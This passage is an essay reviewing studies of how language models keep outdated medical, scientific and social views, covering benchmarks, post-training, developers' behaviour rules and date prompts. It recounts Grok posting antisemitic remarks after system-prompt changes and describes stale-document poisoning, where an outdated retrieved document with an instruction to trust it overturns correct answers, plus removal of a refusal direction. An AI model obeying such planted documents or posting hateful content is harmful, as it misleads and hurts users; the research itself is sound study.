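F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses a label) with recall (how many of the cases with that label it finds). The table gives F1 averaged over the three labels. Six of the models agreed slightly more with the outdated verdicts, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 agreed more with the newest ones. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, which had extra training on medical papers, were no more up to date than the general models.

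These figures are weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than they look. A model that picked labels at random would match the outdated verdict a third of the time, and none of the eight models is far from that. "Not enough information" was also more common among the outdated verdicts (237 of the 512 questions) than among the newest (160), because new trials often settle an open question. Without knowing any medicine, a model that always answered "supported" would match 43 per cent of the newest verdicts and 30 per cent of the outdated ones, while one that always answered "not enough information" would match 31 and 46 per cent respectively and look badly out of date.

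This may explain part of Llama 3.3's lead. Its precision against the outdated verdicts was 38.9 and its recall 36.6, but its F1 was only 26.7. F1 falls that far below both when a model uses some labels much more or less often than they occur. The gap was smaller against the newest verdicts, as one would expect if Llama seldom answered "not enough information". OLMo 2 shows a milder form of this pattern. Vladika and colleagues don't report how often each model used each label, so their suggestion that Llama had better data, or gave more weight to recent text, remains a guess.

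Other results from the study are better evidence that models keep relying on old reviews. In 2014 Cochrane found that probiotics prevent a dangerous bowel disease in premature babies, but in 2023 it called for more and better trials. Mistral answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review. On the full set of 16,501 questions, which includes the 512, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to 2023. GPT-4o referred to "studies" in 13,493 answers but named Cochrane in only two, so a reader usually couldn't tell whether the evidence was out of date.

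The researchers also searched Dolma, the open corpus they identify as OLMo 2's training data, for the title of every review. Titles of older reviews appeared more often, which fits the earlier evidence that old text has had more time to spread. But OLMo 2 was one of the two models that agreed better with the newest verdicts, so its answers didn't simply follow the number of mentions. A title count also doesn't distinguish papers that rely on a review from papers that describe it as out of date.

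### Guidelines with a year attached

A newer test found models much more up to date. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected successive guidelines from the same medical societies and used language models to pick out recommendations that had changed. They used these to build TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions.

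One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with diabetes, a large waist and a body mass index of 24.2, and asks how to diagnose her under the Korean obesity society's 2024 guideline. The society's 2022 guideline defined obesity as an index of 25 or more, so she would not have been diagnosed as obese. The 2024 guideline also considers body fat and related illness, and the correct answer is that she has clinical obesity. Every question has one option that follows the newer guideline, one that follows the older, two plausible wrong answers and "I do not know".

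| Model | Newer guideline | Older guideline | Other wrong options | "I do not know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |

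When GPT-5 answered incorrectly, it chose the older guideline about five times out of six, although two other wrong options were available. Most of its mistakes therefore came from outdated medical guidance rather than confusion about the subject.

Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the models' training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text, which probably explains the decline before the cutoff. But a model can't have read a guideline published after its cutoff. If it still chooses the right option, it may have learned about the underlying research earlier, or the question may contain a clue. The option from the newer guideline is the longest in both of the sample questions that Guan and colleagues print in full. They told the model that wrote the questions to keep the options similar in length,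 but it doesn't seem to have done so reliably.

The researchers then changed only the year in each question, to that of the older guideline. For the Korean patient, the correct answer under the 2022 guideline is that she isn't obese. GPT-5 got 37.7 per cent of these historical questions right, compared with 79.7 per cent of the originals. (The 79.7 per cent excludes "I do not know" and invalid answers. With them included, it is 70.7 per cent.) Across the models, accuracy on the historical questions was between 25 and 54 per cent of what it was on the originals.

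Guan and colleagues take this as a sign that models may lose older knowledge during training. But GPT-5 chose the older guideline in most of its wrong answers to the original questions, so it had kept at least some of that knowledge. It may have learned both versions and give too little weight to the year. If models tend to choose the longer option, that would also raise their scores on the original questions and lower them on the historical ones.

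In another test, models had to say whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6 per cent of cases, and most of its answers followed no clear pattern. The scoring was harsh, though, because a model had to accept the old recommendation for every year before the change, even if the old guideline came out as late as 2018. A model that correctly said no such guideline existed in 2000 would have lost credit.

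This weakness could matter for claims that were stigmatized for a time, because users also ask about the history of a dispute. A model that applies today's guideline to 2022 might also tell a user that scientists were openly discussing a laboratory origin of COVID-19 in early 2020.

### Why the medical studies seem to disagree

In MedChangeQA, most models' answers matched outdated verdicts slightly better than current ones. In TempoMed-Bench, every model chose the newer guideline more often than the older one, by a ratio of about two to nearly six. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B were tested on both, so newer models don't explain the difference. GPT-4o gave the outdated answer in 39.4 per cent of cases in MedChangeQA and 7.6 per cent in TempoMed-Bench.

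Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions are worded. TempoMed-Bench names the guideline and its year, which indicates the version to give. Such a cue can have a large effect. In *Set the Clock*, naming the year and adding a few examples raised Llama 2's score for 2022 by more than half. MedChangeQA asks only whether a treatment works, without indicating whether the answer should reflect the evidence as of 2011 or 2019.

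The answer format also affects how out of date a model looks. Random guesses match the outdated verdict a third of the time with three labels and a fifth of the time with five options. GPT-4o also answered "I do not know" to more than a third of the guideline questions, which lowered its share of outdated answers. On MedChangeQA, the closest option was "not enough information", which was often the outdated verdict, so cautious answers there made a model look more out of date. Among answers to the guideline questions that followed either the older or the newer guideline, GPT-4o chose the newer one 86 per cent of the time and GPT-5 82 per cent.

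The models have probably read much more about revised guidelines than about changed Cochrane verdicts. A revised guideline usually replaces one recommended action with another, and doctors, hospitals and exam guides then repeat the new one. A Cochrane verdict may move from "not enough information" to "supported" because of two more trials that few people outside the field noticed.

No one has separated these explanations. A researcher could do so by removing the years from TempoMed-Bench's questions, adding years to MedChangeQA's, and rerunning the same models on both sets. Until then, neither study gives a general rate of outdated answers. MedChangeQA is closer to what people usually type into a chatbot, since few patients name a guideline and its year, but its three labels measure knowledge poorly.

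Both tests involve views that changed because of new evidence and carried little or no stigma, so the results apply best to cases like the advice on peanuts. They also suggest that the wording of a question could greatly affect a model's answers about stigmatized claims. For example, the same model might give quite different answers to "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" and "What did WHO's advisory group conclude in 2025 about the origin of COVID-19?"

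### Papers that journals have withdrawn

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that the paper is unreliable, but language models can still fail to recognize the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, because the models were more likely to have been trained on text about those retractions. GPT-OSS-120B identified 18 per cent of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16 per cent and DeepSeek R1 12 per cent. For 125 of the papers, none of the models recognized the retraction.

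Luck does not explain the few successes, because all three models recognized the same 14 papers as retracted, and fewer than one would be expected by chance. When Thelwall gave the models the titles and abstracts of thousands of papers in good standing, they wrongly called a paper retracted in fewer than one answer in a thousand. But when they correctly identified a retraction, they often got the reason wrong. Gemma said a famous paper on superconductivity was retracted for data fabrication, while the journal's notice described problems with the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

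All 161 retractions took place before October 2023, at least nine months before the cutoffs Thelwall assumed. GPT-OSS-120B may not have had that margin, because Pęzik and colleagues' test put its cutoff at September 2023, but it still did best of the three models. The wording of the question may have lowered the scores more than the cutoffs did. Thelwall asked the models to answer from the title and abstract, and in many of the wrong answers they said only that the text gave no sign of a retraction. A model that had learned of the retraction in training could still answer this way.

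Thelwall's test also doesn't show whether the models would state the retracted findings as true. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses questions about claims from 91 papers that were in OLMo's training corpus and that journals retracted after 2024. OLMo 3 7B gave the retracted paper's answer to about 85 per cent of the questions. The test included only questions that OLMo already answered consistently, so this figure doesn't estimate how common such answers are. The retractions were also too recent for the training data to have contained much about them.

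The researchers also tried to remove the claims from OLMo by training it to stop giving the paper's answers to one set of questions. The share of those questions on which it gave the paper's answers fell from 88 to 45 per cent. On differently worded questions about the same claims, the share fell only from 85 to 78 per cent. A developer who corrects a model's answer to one phrasing of a disputed question may therefore leave its answers to other phrasings almost unchanged.

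Social priming is similar in that a finding lost its standing while copies of the original remained online, but journals never retracted most of the priming papers. Models rarely connect a retraction notice with the paper it concerns, so they probably don't reliably connect a replication from 2012 with every textbook that describes the walking study. However, the failure of social priming became well known, and far more has been written about it than about most retractions.

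### Shifts in public values

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether language models can simulate the ordinary people whose judgement courts use as a standard in negligence cases. It warns of a "democratic lag", in which models reflect the majority opinion of the past. The paper argues this point without measuring the lag, but surveys make it possible to check.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared answers from models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with people's answers to the World Values Survey, which has asked about religion, politics and morality in many countries since 1981. The comparison used 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three rounds. For the five countries whose opinions the models matched well, the models' answers were closest to the latest round. The researchers suggest this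 is partly because the people who rate models' answers during post-training hold present-day views.

The survey rounds are several years apart, so a model's answers can match the latest round best and still be out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, looked more closely at four recent models, from OpenAI (GPT-5.5), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8), Alibaba (Qwen3.6-Plus) and Google (Gemini 3.6 Flash). The study used ten of the survey's measures, including how justifiable people consider homosexuality and abortion, for 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. For each question, a model estimated what share of a country's population would give each answer, and was only sometimes told the survey year.

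The researchers combined the answers into a position on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with physical and economic security to concern with tolerance and self-expression. A country's successive surveys form a path on this map. To find countries that had turned back, the researchers divided the distance between the start and end of the path by its total length. The result is 1 for a straight path and near 0 for a country that returned to its starting point. Seven countries were candidates for a reversal.

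The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed position but several years behind it. They captured only part of the change in opinion, exaggerated the change in countries where opinion had hardly moved, and rarely reproduced a reversal of opinion.

Among direct tests of models' answers, these results come closest to covering an acceptability reversal. In many countries, saying that homosexuality is justifiable once carried a heavy penalty and now carries much less. The survey also measures opinion without relying on what people chose to publish, and most stigmatized claims lack such a measure. It is imperfect because people may also hide an unpopular view from an interviewer.

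But a model in this study is estimating what other people think. It can describe a country's attitudes correctly without sharing them, and no trial or genome study could settle a moral judgement. The results make it plausible that models are a few years behind on what people will accept and handle a change in the direction of attitudes badly. The results don't show how a model would answer when asked whether a formerly disreputable factual claim is true.

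### Claims that used to carry a stigma

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of what models say about the origin of COVID-19, either across versions of one model or across models with different training cutoffs. The same seems true of other factual claims that went from stigmatized to respectable.

Single answers are easy to find but show little. In CIRCA's art project *Ai vs AI*, the artist Ai Weiwei and ChatGPT answer the same questions, including one about the pandemic. ChatGPT replied that the virus is thought to have come from animals, and that its exact source and route to humans remain unknown. It didn't mention a laboratory. The page doesn't give the answer's date or the version of ChatGPT. Even with both, one couldn't tell whether the omission came from the dismissals of a laboratory origin in 2020, the virology research of 2022 or a tendency to give short answers.

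Audits have tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, but they weren't designed to study claims whose accepted view had changed. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested seven chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, on nine theories. Five were well known and thoroughly debunked, and four had arisen from news events at the time. The chatbots tended to describe each theory, call it a conspiracy theory and counter it with facts, though how firmly they did so varied with the chatbot and the theory. That is a reasonable response to the claim that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the audits leave open whether a chatbot stops calling a claim a conspiracy theory when the people who called it that have changed their minds.

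A medical audit from February 2025 has a similar limit. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five areas, including vaccines, cancer and nutrition, and rated about half the answers as problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the scoring followed the scientific consensus and paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. Such a test can detect when a chatbot takes a bad claim too seriously, but it isn't designed to detect when one dismisses a claim because experts once dismissed it. For example, in the spring of 2020, a scorer who followed WHO would have marked down an answer that called COVID-19 airborne.

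Researchers can compare versions of a model. Euronews (2025) reports a study in which Chinese researchers gave several versions of ChatGPT the 62 questions of an online political test, more than 3,000 times each, and found that the answers had moved to the right but remained left-libertarian overall. Researchers could make a similar comparison for the laboratory hypothesis using open-weight models. GPT-J-6B's training data ended before the claim became respectable, and Llama 3.1's ended after. These two models also differ in many other ways, so a careful study would need many models whose training data ended before May 2021 and many whose data ended later.

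Until someone does this, the medical studies are the best available substitute, though they suit some cases better than others. They show that models still give answers that experts have abandoned, and that accuracy on newer material starts to fall well before the training cutoff. These findings don't depend on why the older text was more plentiful, so it is reasonable to expect a model to sometimes repeat the spring 2020 advice about droplets and surfaces, particularly when a question includes no date.

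Answers about the laboratory hypothesis are harder to score. In the medical tests, an answer is out of date if it matches a verdict that the same organization has since replaced. But the White House and WHO's advisory group published conflicting positions on the virus's origin in 2025, so there is no single newest verdict. The labels also wouldn't capture how stigma affects tone. Two models could both answer "not enough information" about a laboratory accident, while one described it as an open question and the other as a conspiracy theory that nobody has disproved.

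It isn't clear whether the lag would be larger or smaller for the origin of COVID-19 than in the medical cases. Cochrane's reviewers could publish "not enough information" in 2011 without risk, so the older text represents their doubts fairly. Scientists who doubted the natural origin of COVID-19 in early 2020 mostly kept their doubts out of print, which should make a model favor the old view more than it does in the medical cases. But the laboratory hypothesis has had years of news coverage since May 2021, far more than any revised Cochrane review, and that could make the lag smaller.

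## How does post-training change what a model says about such claims?

Pretraining uses two decades of text by millions of writers, while post-training reflects judgements that a much smaller group of people made over a few months. If a claim's acceptability changes afterwards, the model may keep answering in the way its developers thought proper before the change, even if it was also trained on newer text.

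### Raters and preference models

Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a preference model, a second model that gives each answer a score *r*, to predict those choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Next, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If this training reached its optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

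old probability × exp(*r* / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

A model pretrained on the invented corpus of 1,200 documents gives "plausible" a probability of 25 per cent. Suppose 80 per cent of raters during the stigma period prefer an answer that calls the claim baseless to one that calls it plausible. The preference model matches them if it scores the "baseless" answer higher by log 4, about 1.39. With β at 0.5, training then multiplies the odds of "baseless" by exp(1.39/0.5), or 16. This raises the odds from 3:1 to 48:1 and lowers the probability of "plausible" to 2 per cent.

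Suppose the developer pretrains a new model on later crawls, in which the two views are equally common, but reuses the old ratings to save money. The new model gives "plausible" a probability of about 6 per cent. For the finished model to be evenly split, "plausible" would have to make up 94 per cent of the views in its training text. The 80 per cent and the β are made up, and real training stops short of the optimum, but old ratings would shift the model in the same direction with other values.

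Post-training can change what a model says about a claim even if raters never saw a question about it. If raters reward answers that sound like a health agency, the preference model can learn to score such answers highly in general, including on subjects that nobody rated.

Old post-training data can make a model's answers more out of date, as Zhao and colleagues found when they trained Llama 2 on Natural Questions. That dataset covers ordinary facts, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is for claims that raters would have been embarrassed to endorse.

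### Models before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compares how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right before and after post-training, using factual questions from part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The report uses expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by the model's confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after, so the average gap grew from under one percentage point to more than seven.

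Exam questions have settled answers, and giving them carries no social penalty. But if post-training distorts confidence in the same way on disputed claims, a model could sound nearly certain about them even when its training text was divided.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers with people's answers on about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Models that had only been pretrained came closest to the answers of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained on human feedback came closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of OpenAI's post-trained models put more than 99 per cent of its probability on approving of President Biden, although the public was divided at the time.

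Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of their open models already had their political leaning before post-training. The two studies tested different models and asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Post-training may mostly exaggerate an existing leaning in some models and replace it in others.

No published study seems to compare pretrained and post-trained models on factual claims that were once stigmatized. OLMo would suit such a comparison, since its developers release both versions. A fair test would give both the same unfinished sentence, such as "The theory that the coronavirus escaped from a laboratory is", and compare the probabilities they assign to possible endings. A chat-style question would partly measure whether the pretrained model responds to questions with answers.

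### Refusals and stock caveats

Developers also train models on examples of refusals and answers that open with a warning. If examples from 2020 answered questions about a Chinese bioweapon with a reminder about misinformation, a model could learn to give the same reminder whenever someone mentions a laboratory. New evidence about the virus wouldn't necessarily weaken that habit, because the topic triggers it.

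Preventing a model from refusing a question doesn't make its answer less biased. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten post-trained models which demographic group best fitted a description, such as a student admitted to a prestigious university. The models tended to refuse. The researchers averaged the difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then removed that direction while the model answered. Llama 3.1 8B then chose "liberal" for the admitted student 360 per cent more often than it would have if it had chosen evenly among the groups.

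Removing the refusal direction could itself have created a bias, but when Himelstein and colleagues checked this on a standard bias test, most scores barely changed. Every model in the study had already been post-trained, so the study can't show at which stage the preferences arose. Stereotypes about groups also differ from claims about a virus, but a model trained to avoid the laboratory question may likewise still have an answer to it, and that answer might be the dismissal it learned from text written in 2020.

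Caveats can disappear quickly from a product that its developer keeps revising. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut unnecessary caveats, and further style changes that month and in May. Old models last longer outside such products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but still let developers build on it. The copies of GPT-OSS-120B that people have downloaded since August 2025 stay the same unless the people running them make changes.

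### What the published rules ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version in May 2024, which included the defaults "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The February 2025 revision put more weight on intellectual freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes one of its principles, "Seek the truth together", as helping users make their own decisions without steering them.

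OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) says the model should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several perspectives, it should cover them "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

However, how widely a claim is accepted can differ from how well the evidence supports it. In the spring of 2020, the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident had very little acceptance, but hardly anyone had been able to look for evidence of one. A model that dismissed the idea in one sentence could have been following the rule. The rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, which matters in 2026, when the White House and most virologists disagree about the origin of the virus.

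Two other passages counter stigma more directly. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", OpenAI warns that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The model may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't offer "blanket condemnation". A model that followed both passages would have discussed the laboratory hypothesis in 2020 and probably avoided calling it a debunked conspiracy theory.

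The revision of 18 August 2026 clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance is useful when someone asks why NASA faked the moon landings, but riskier during a stigma period. In April 2020, a model that relied on the WHO would have wrongly corrected a user who asked how to protect a classroom from airborne coronavirus.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) lists "Providing balanced perspectives on controversial topics" as a default. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn it off, for example in a debate-practice app, but they can't have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Under the document's honesty guidance, Claude should also have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies.

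That last request separates evidence from official acceptance more clearly than OpenAI's wording does. It is also harder to follow, because the model must judge evidence it knows mostly from text written under the same pressures as the official statements. The default of giving balanced answers has a different weakness, because it applies only to topics the model already treats as controversial. A model that learned in 2020 to treat the laboratory hypothesis as simply false would not apply that default.

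In November 2025, Anthropic described how it trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which includes treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement (Fortune, 2025). It has also tried to measure this balance by giving Claude pairs of requests from opposing sides and having another language model grade the two replies.

Graders sometimes apply different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one merely observed that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude, acting as grader, marked such pairs as failing. A model might well reply this way about a once-stigmatized claim, since such a reply offends nobody and gives the user no information about the evidence.

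Covering both sides in equal depth is reasonable for arguments about tax rates, but it can overstate the weaker side of a factual claim. This would happen if a model defended the old peanut advice as thoroughly as the LEAP trial's result. A high score for even-handedness therefore doesn't show that a model handles evidence reversals well.

### Old models that interpret new rules

A revised rule has no effect until the developer trains a model on it, and that training often involves an older model. Anthropic, for example, uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses the constitution to construct training data. If an earlier Claude has learned to treat a claim as disreputable, the examples it writes under a new rule may teach the new model to do the same.

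In August 2025, OpenAI compared the preferences of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to a prompt, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI cautioned that this model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. A phrase such as "reliable sources" can be interpreted in many ways, so the model's reading of it could easily reflect that training.

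OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training may lag behind updates to the Spec, which the company usually writes for behaviour zero to three months ahead. In OpenAI's own tests, newer models comply with the Spec better, though the company attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules.

Outside researchers have also found gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts based on the developers' published rules. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's then-current constitution 84 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions. Both models are now old,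 and the averages cover many kinds of behaviour besides disputed facts, but they do show that one can't infer a model's answers from its developer's rules.

### What happened when xAI relaxed the norms

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. Much of its steering goes through a system prompt, a text that the company places in front of every conversation. Post-training teaches the model to obey such texts, so a developer can change what the model is willing to say in minutes, without any new training.

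xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after an incident in May 2025. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. In February, users had found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI withdrew that one as well.

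Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The published line required such claims to be well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline for a time and removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the prompt for Grok's replies on X.

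How much that one line contributed is uncertain. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. On 12 July xAI said that a separate software change had made Grok echo extremist posts from X and had restored older instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. xAI's explanation therefore also attributes the posts partly to an instruction to be less polite. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. The condition about substantiation, wherever it applied, didn't prevent the posts.

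Such an instruction makes disreputable claims easier to state but doesn't help the model tell which of them are true. Suppose 10 out of 100 disreputable claims are true. A model that denies them all is wrong 10 times, and one that asserts them all is wrong 90 times. To do better than denying them all, a model must assert more true claims than false ones, and for that it needs a better way of weighing evidence.

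Musk's plans for training raised the same difficulty. In June he had asked X users for claims that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which xAI would use to train Grok. Czopek found many false claims among the replies, including that second-hand smoke is harmless and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Musk had asked for stigmatised claims and left the people who replied to judge which were true. Unless someone checks such a collection, training on it would build into the model one group's view of what is unfairly suppressed, much as ratings from 2020 could build in another group's view.

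### The US government as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of dogma.

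In its guidance of 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into contracts for language models and to obtain basic documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem can lose the contract. Under the order, companies can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so they have a commercial reason to publish rules like the Model Spec.

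The order states that agencies need accurate answers and that some developers have put ideology first. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Supporters can add that a government may specify what it buys, and that the order does not apply to products for the public. Critics doubt that those products will stay unaffected, because a company may not want to train separate models for the government and the public. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, urged AI companies to resist the order and argued that it pressed them to make their chatbots suit the president's politics. The order also singles out one side's dogma, which is awkward for a rule on neutrality.

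The truth-seeking principle, as written, works fairly well for the question of where COVID-19 came from. A model could report the conclusion of WHO's advisory group, the group's reservations and the disagreement among US intelligence agencies. But the White House has endorsed the laboratory leak theory, and a vendor that wants to keep its contracts may wonder whether the White House would accept that answer as truthful. The order provides no way to settle a factual dispute between the two.

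## Do dates or newer documents in the prompt correct the answer?

Retraining a large model to correct one outdated answer is slow and expensive, so developers and users usually change the prompt instead. They can state the current year, add a newer document or explain what has changed. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model learned from older text can still influence the answer.

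### Stating the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues, who used verb tense to estimate where a model's training data ends, also asked models what year it was. They ran both tests with a system prompt that said "The current year is" followed by a target year, for every year from 1900 to 2250. A one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, fine-tuned on prompts containing such a line, named the target year 94.6 per cent of the time. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7 per cent of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model answered 1988 but still favoured the past tense for every year before 2022.

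Some larger models did better. Qwen3.5-27B always declared the target year, and its tenses matched that year in 53.3 per cent of cases, while no other model in the comparison reached 40 per cent. Fine-tuning models on text with every year shifted by a fixed amount changed the year they declared, but the tenses matched the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights could change either the declared year or the year implied by the tenses, but not both at once.

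The models learn to state the current year during post-training, but their use of tense comes from pretraining. If the standard description of a claim behaves like tense, a model could correctly give the year as 2026 and still describe the laboratory hypothesis in the terms used in 2020. This is a guess, because grammar may be harder to change than a description, and a test on facts gives a more encouraging result.

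On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the reform and found that at least 20 had learned about it. But when asked, without a date, which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11 per cent of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that share, in the best case to 100 per cent.

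The position of the date also mattered. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the day's date in the system prompt and switched off the models' reasoning. Ten of 12 models still named only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of their answers. For most models, the same date worked better inside the question. When the models could reason and the question began with an "as of" date, seven of eight never gave only the old province. These were single runs added after the main experiment, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some chat software automatically inserts the date in the system prompt, where it was less effective for most models.

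A date can therefore prompt a model to use newer knowledge it already has. For a Vietnamese address, each date has one correct answer, which the government published. In a question about the origin of COVID-19, a date would more likely lead the model to repeat what people were writing that year. That helps a user who wants to know what people thought in 2021, but not one who wants to know what the evidence supports.

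Studies of date prompts tend to exclude questions about social acceptability by design. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests whether a prompt can make a model answer as if its knowledge ended earlier. The instructions for writing its factual questions require a yes-or-no answer that changed because of a specific event. They also rule out opinion and advise against "slow, unclear transitions". Most changes in social acceptability would fail at least one of these conditions.

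### Supplying a document

Retrieval means searching for documents when a user asks a question and adding them to the prompt. It can give a model information that its training data lacked, but it can also find an old document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studies this problem using 317 reversals collected from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal change it describes is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop requiring judges to defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws. Each reversal has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a document supporting each answer.

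Ahmed and colleagues first tested 12 models on the medical questions without any documents, comparing recent reversals with 33 that had been settled for years. Claude Opus 4.5 answered all of the settled questions correctly and 87 per cent of the recent ones. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on the settled questions and 76 per cent on the recent ones, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 97 and 61 per cent. The drop was statistically significant for ten of the 12 models. The recent questions may be harder, since the two sets contain different questions, but the other medical tests show the same pattern.

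The researchers then added an outdated document and measured the poisoning rate, which counts only the questions a model could answer correctly on its own:

poisoning rate = (questions right without the document but not with it) / (questions right without the document).

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
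| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 separately from the other 12 models, with few questions outside medicine. It gave the current answer to at least 92 per cent of the questions in every field, but one outdated document in the prompt changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

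The rates for the four open models partly reflect how readily they follow instructions. The prompt falsely called the document "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. A careful person with the same instructions might have given the same answers. With a neutral label and no instruction, the medical poisoning rate was 37 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and 30 per cent for the smaller Llama. Adding only the instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 75 and 66 per cent. The lower figures are a better guide to ordinary retrieval, and they are still high for models that could otherwise answer correctly.

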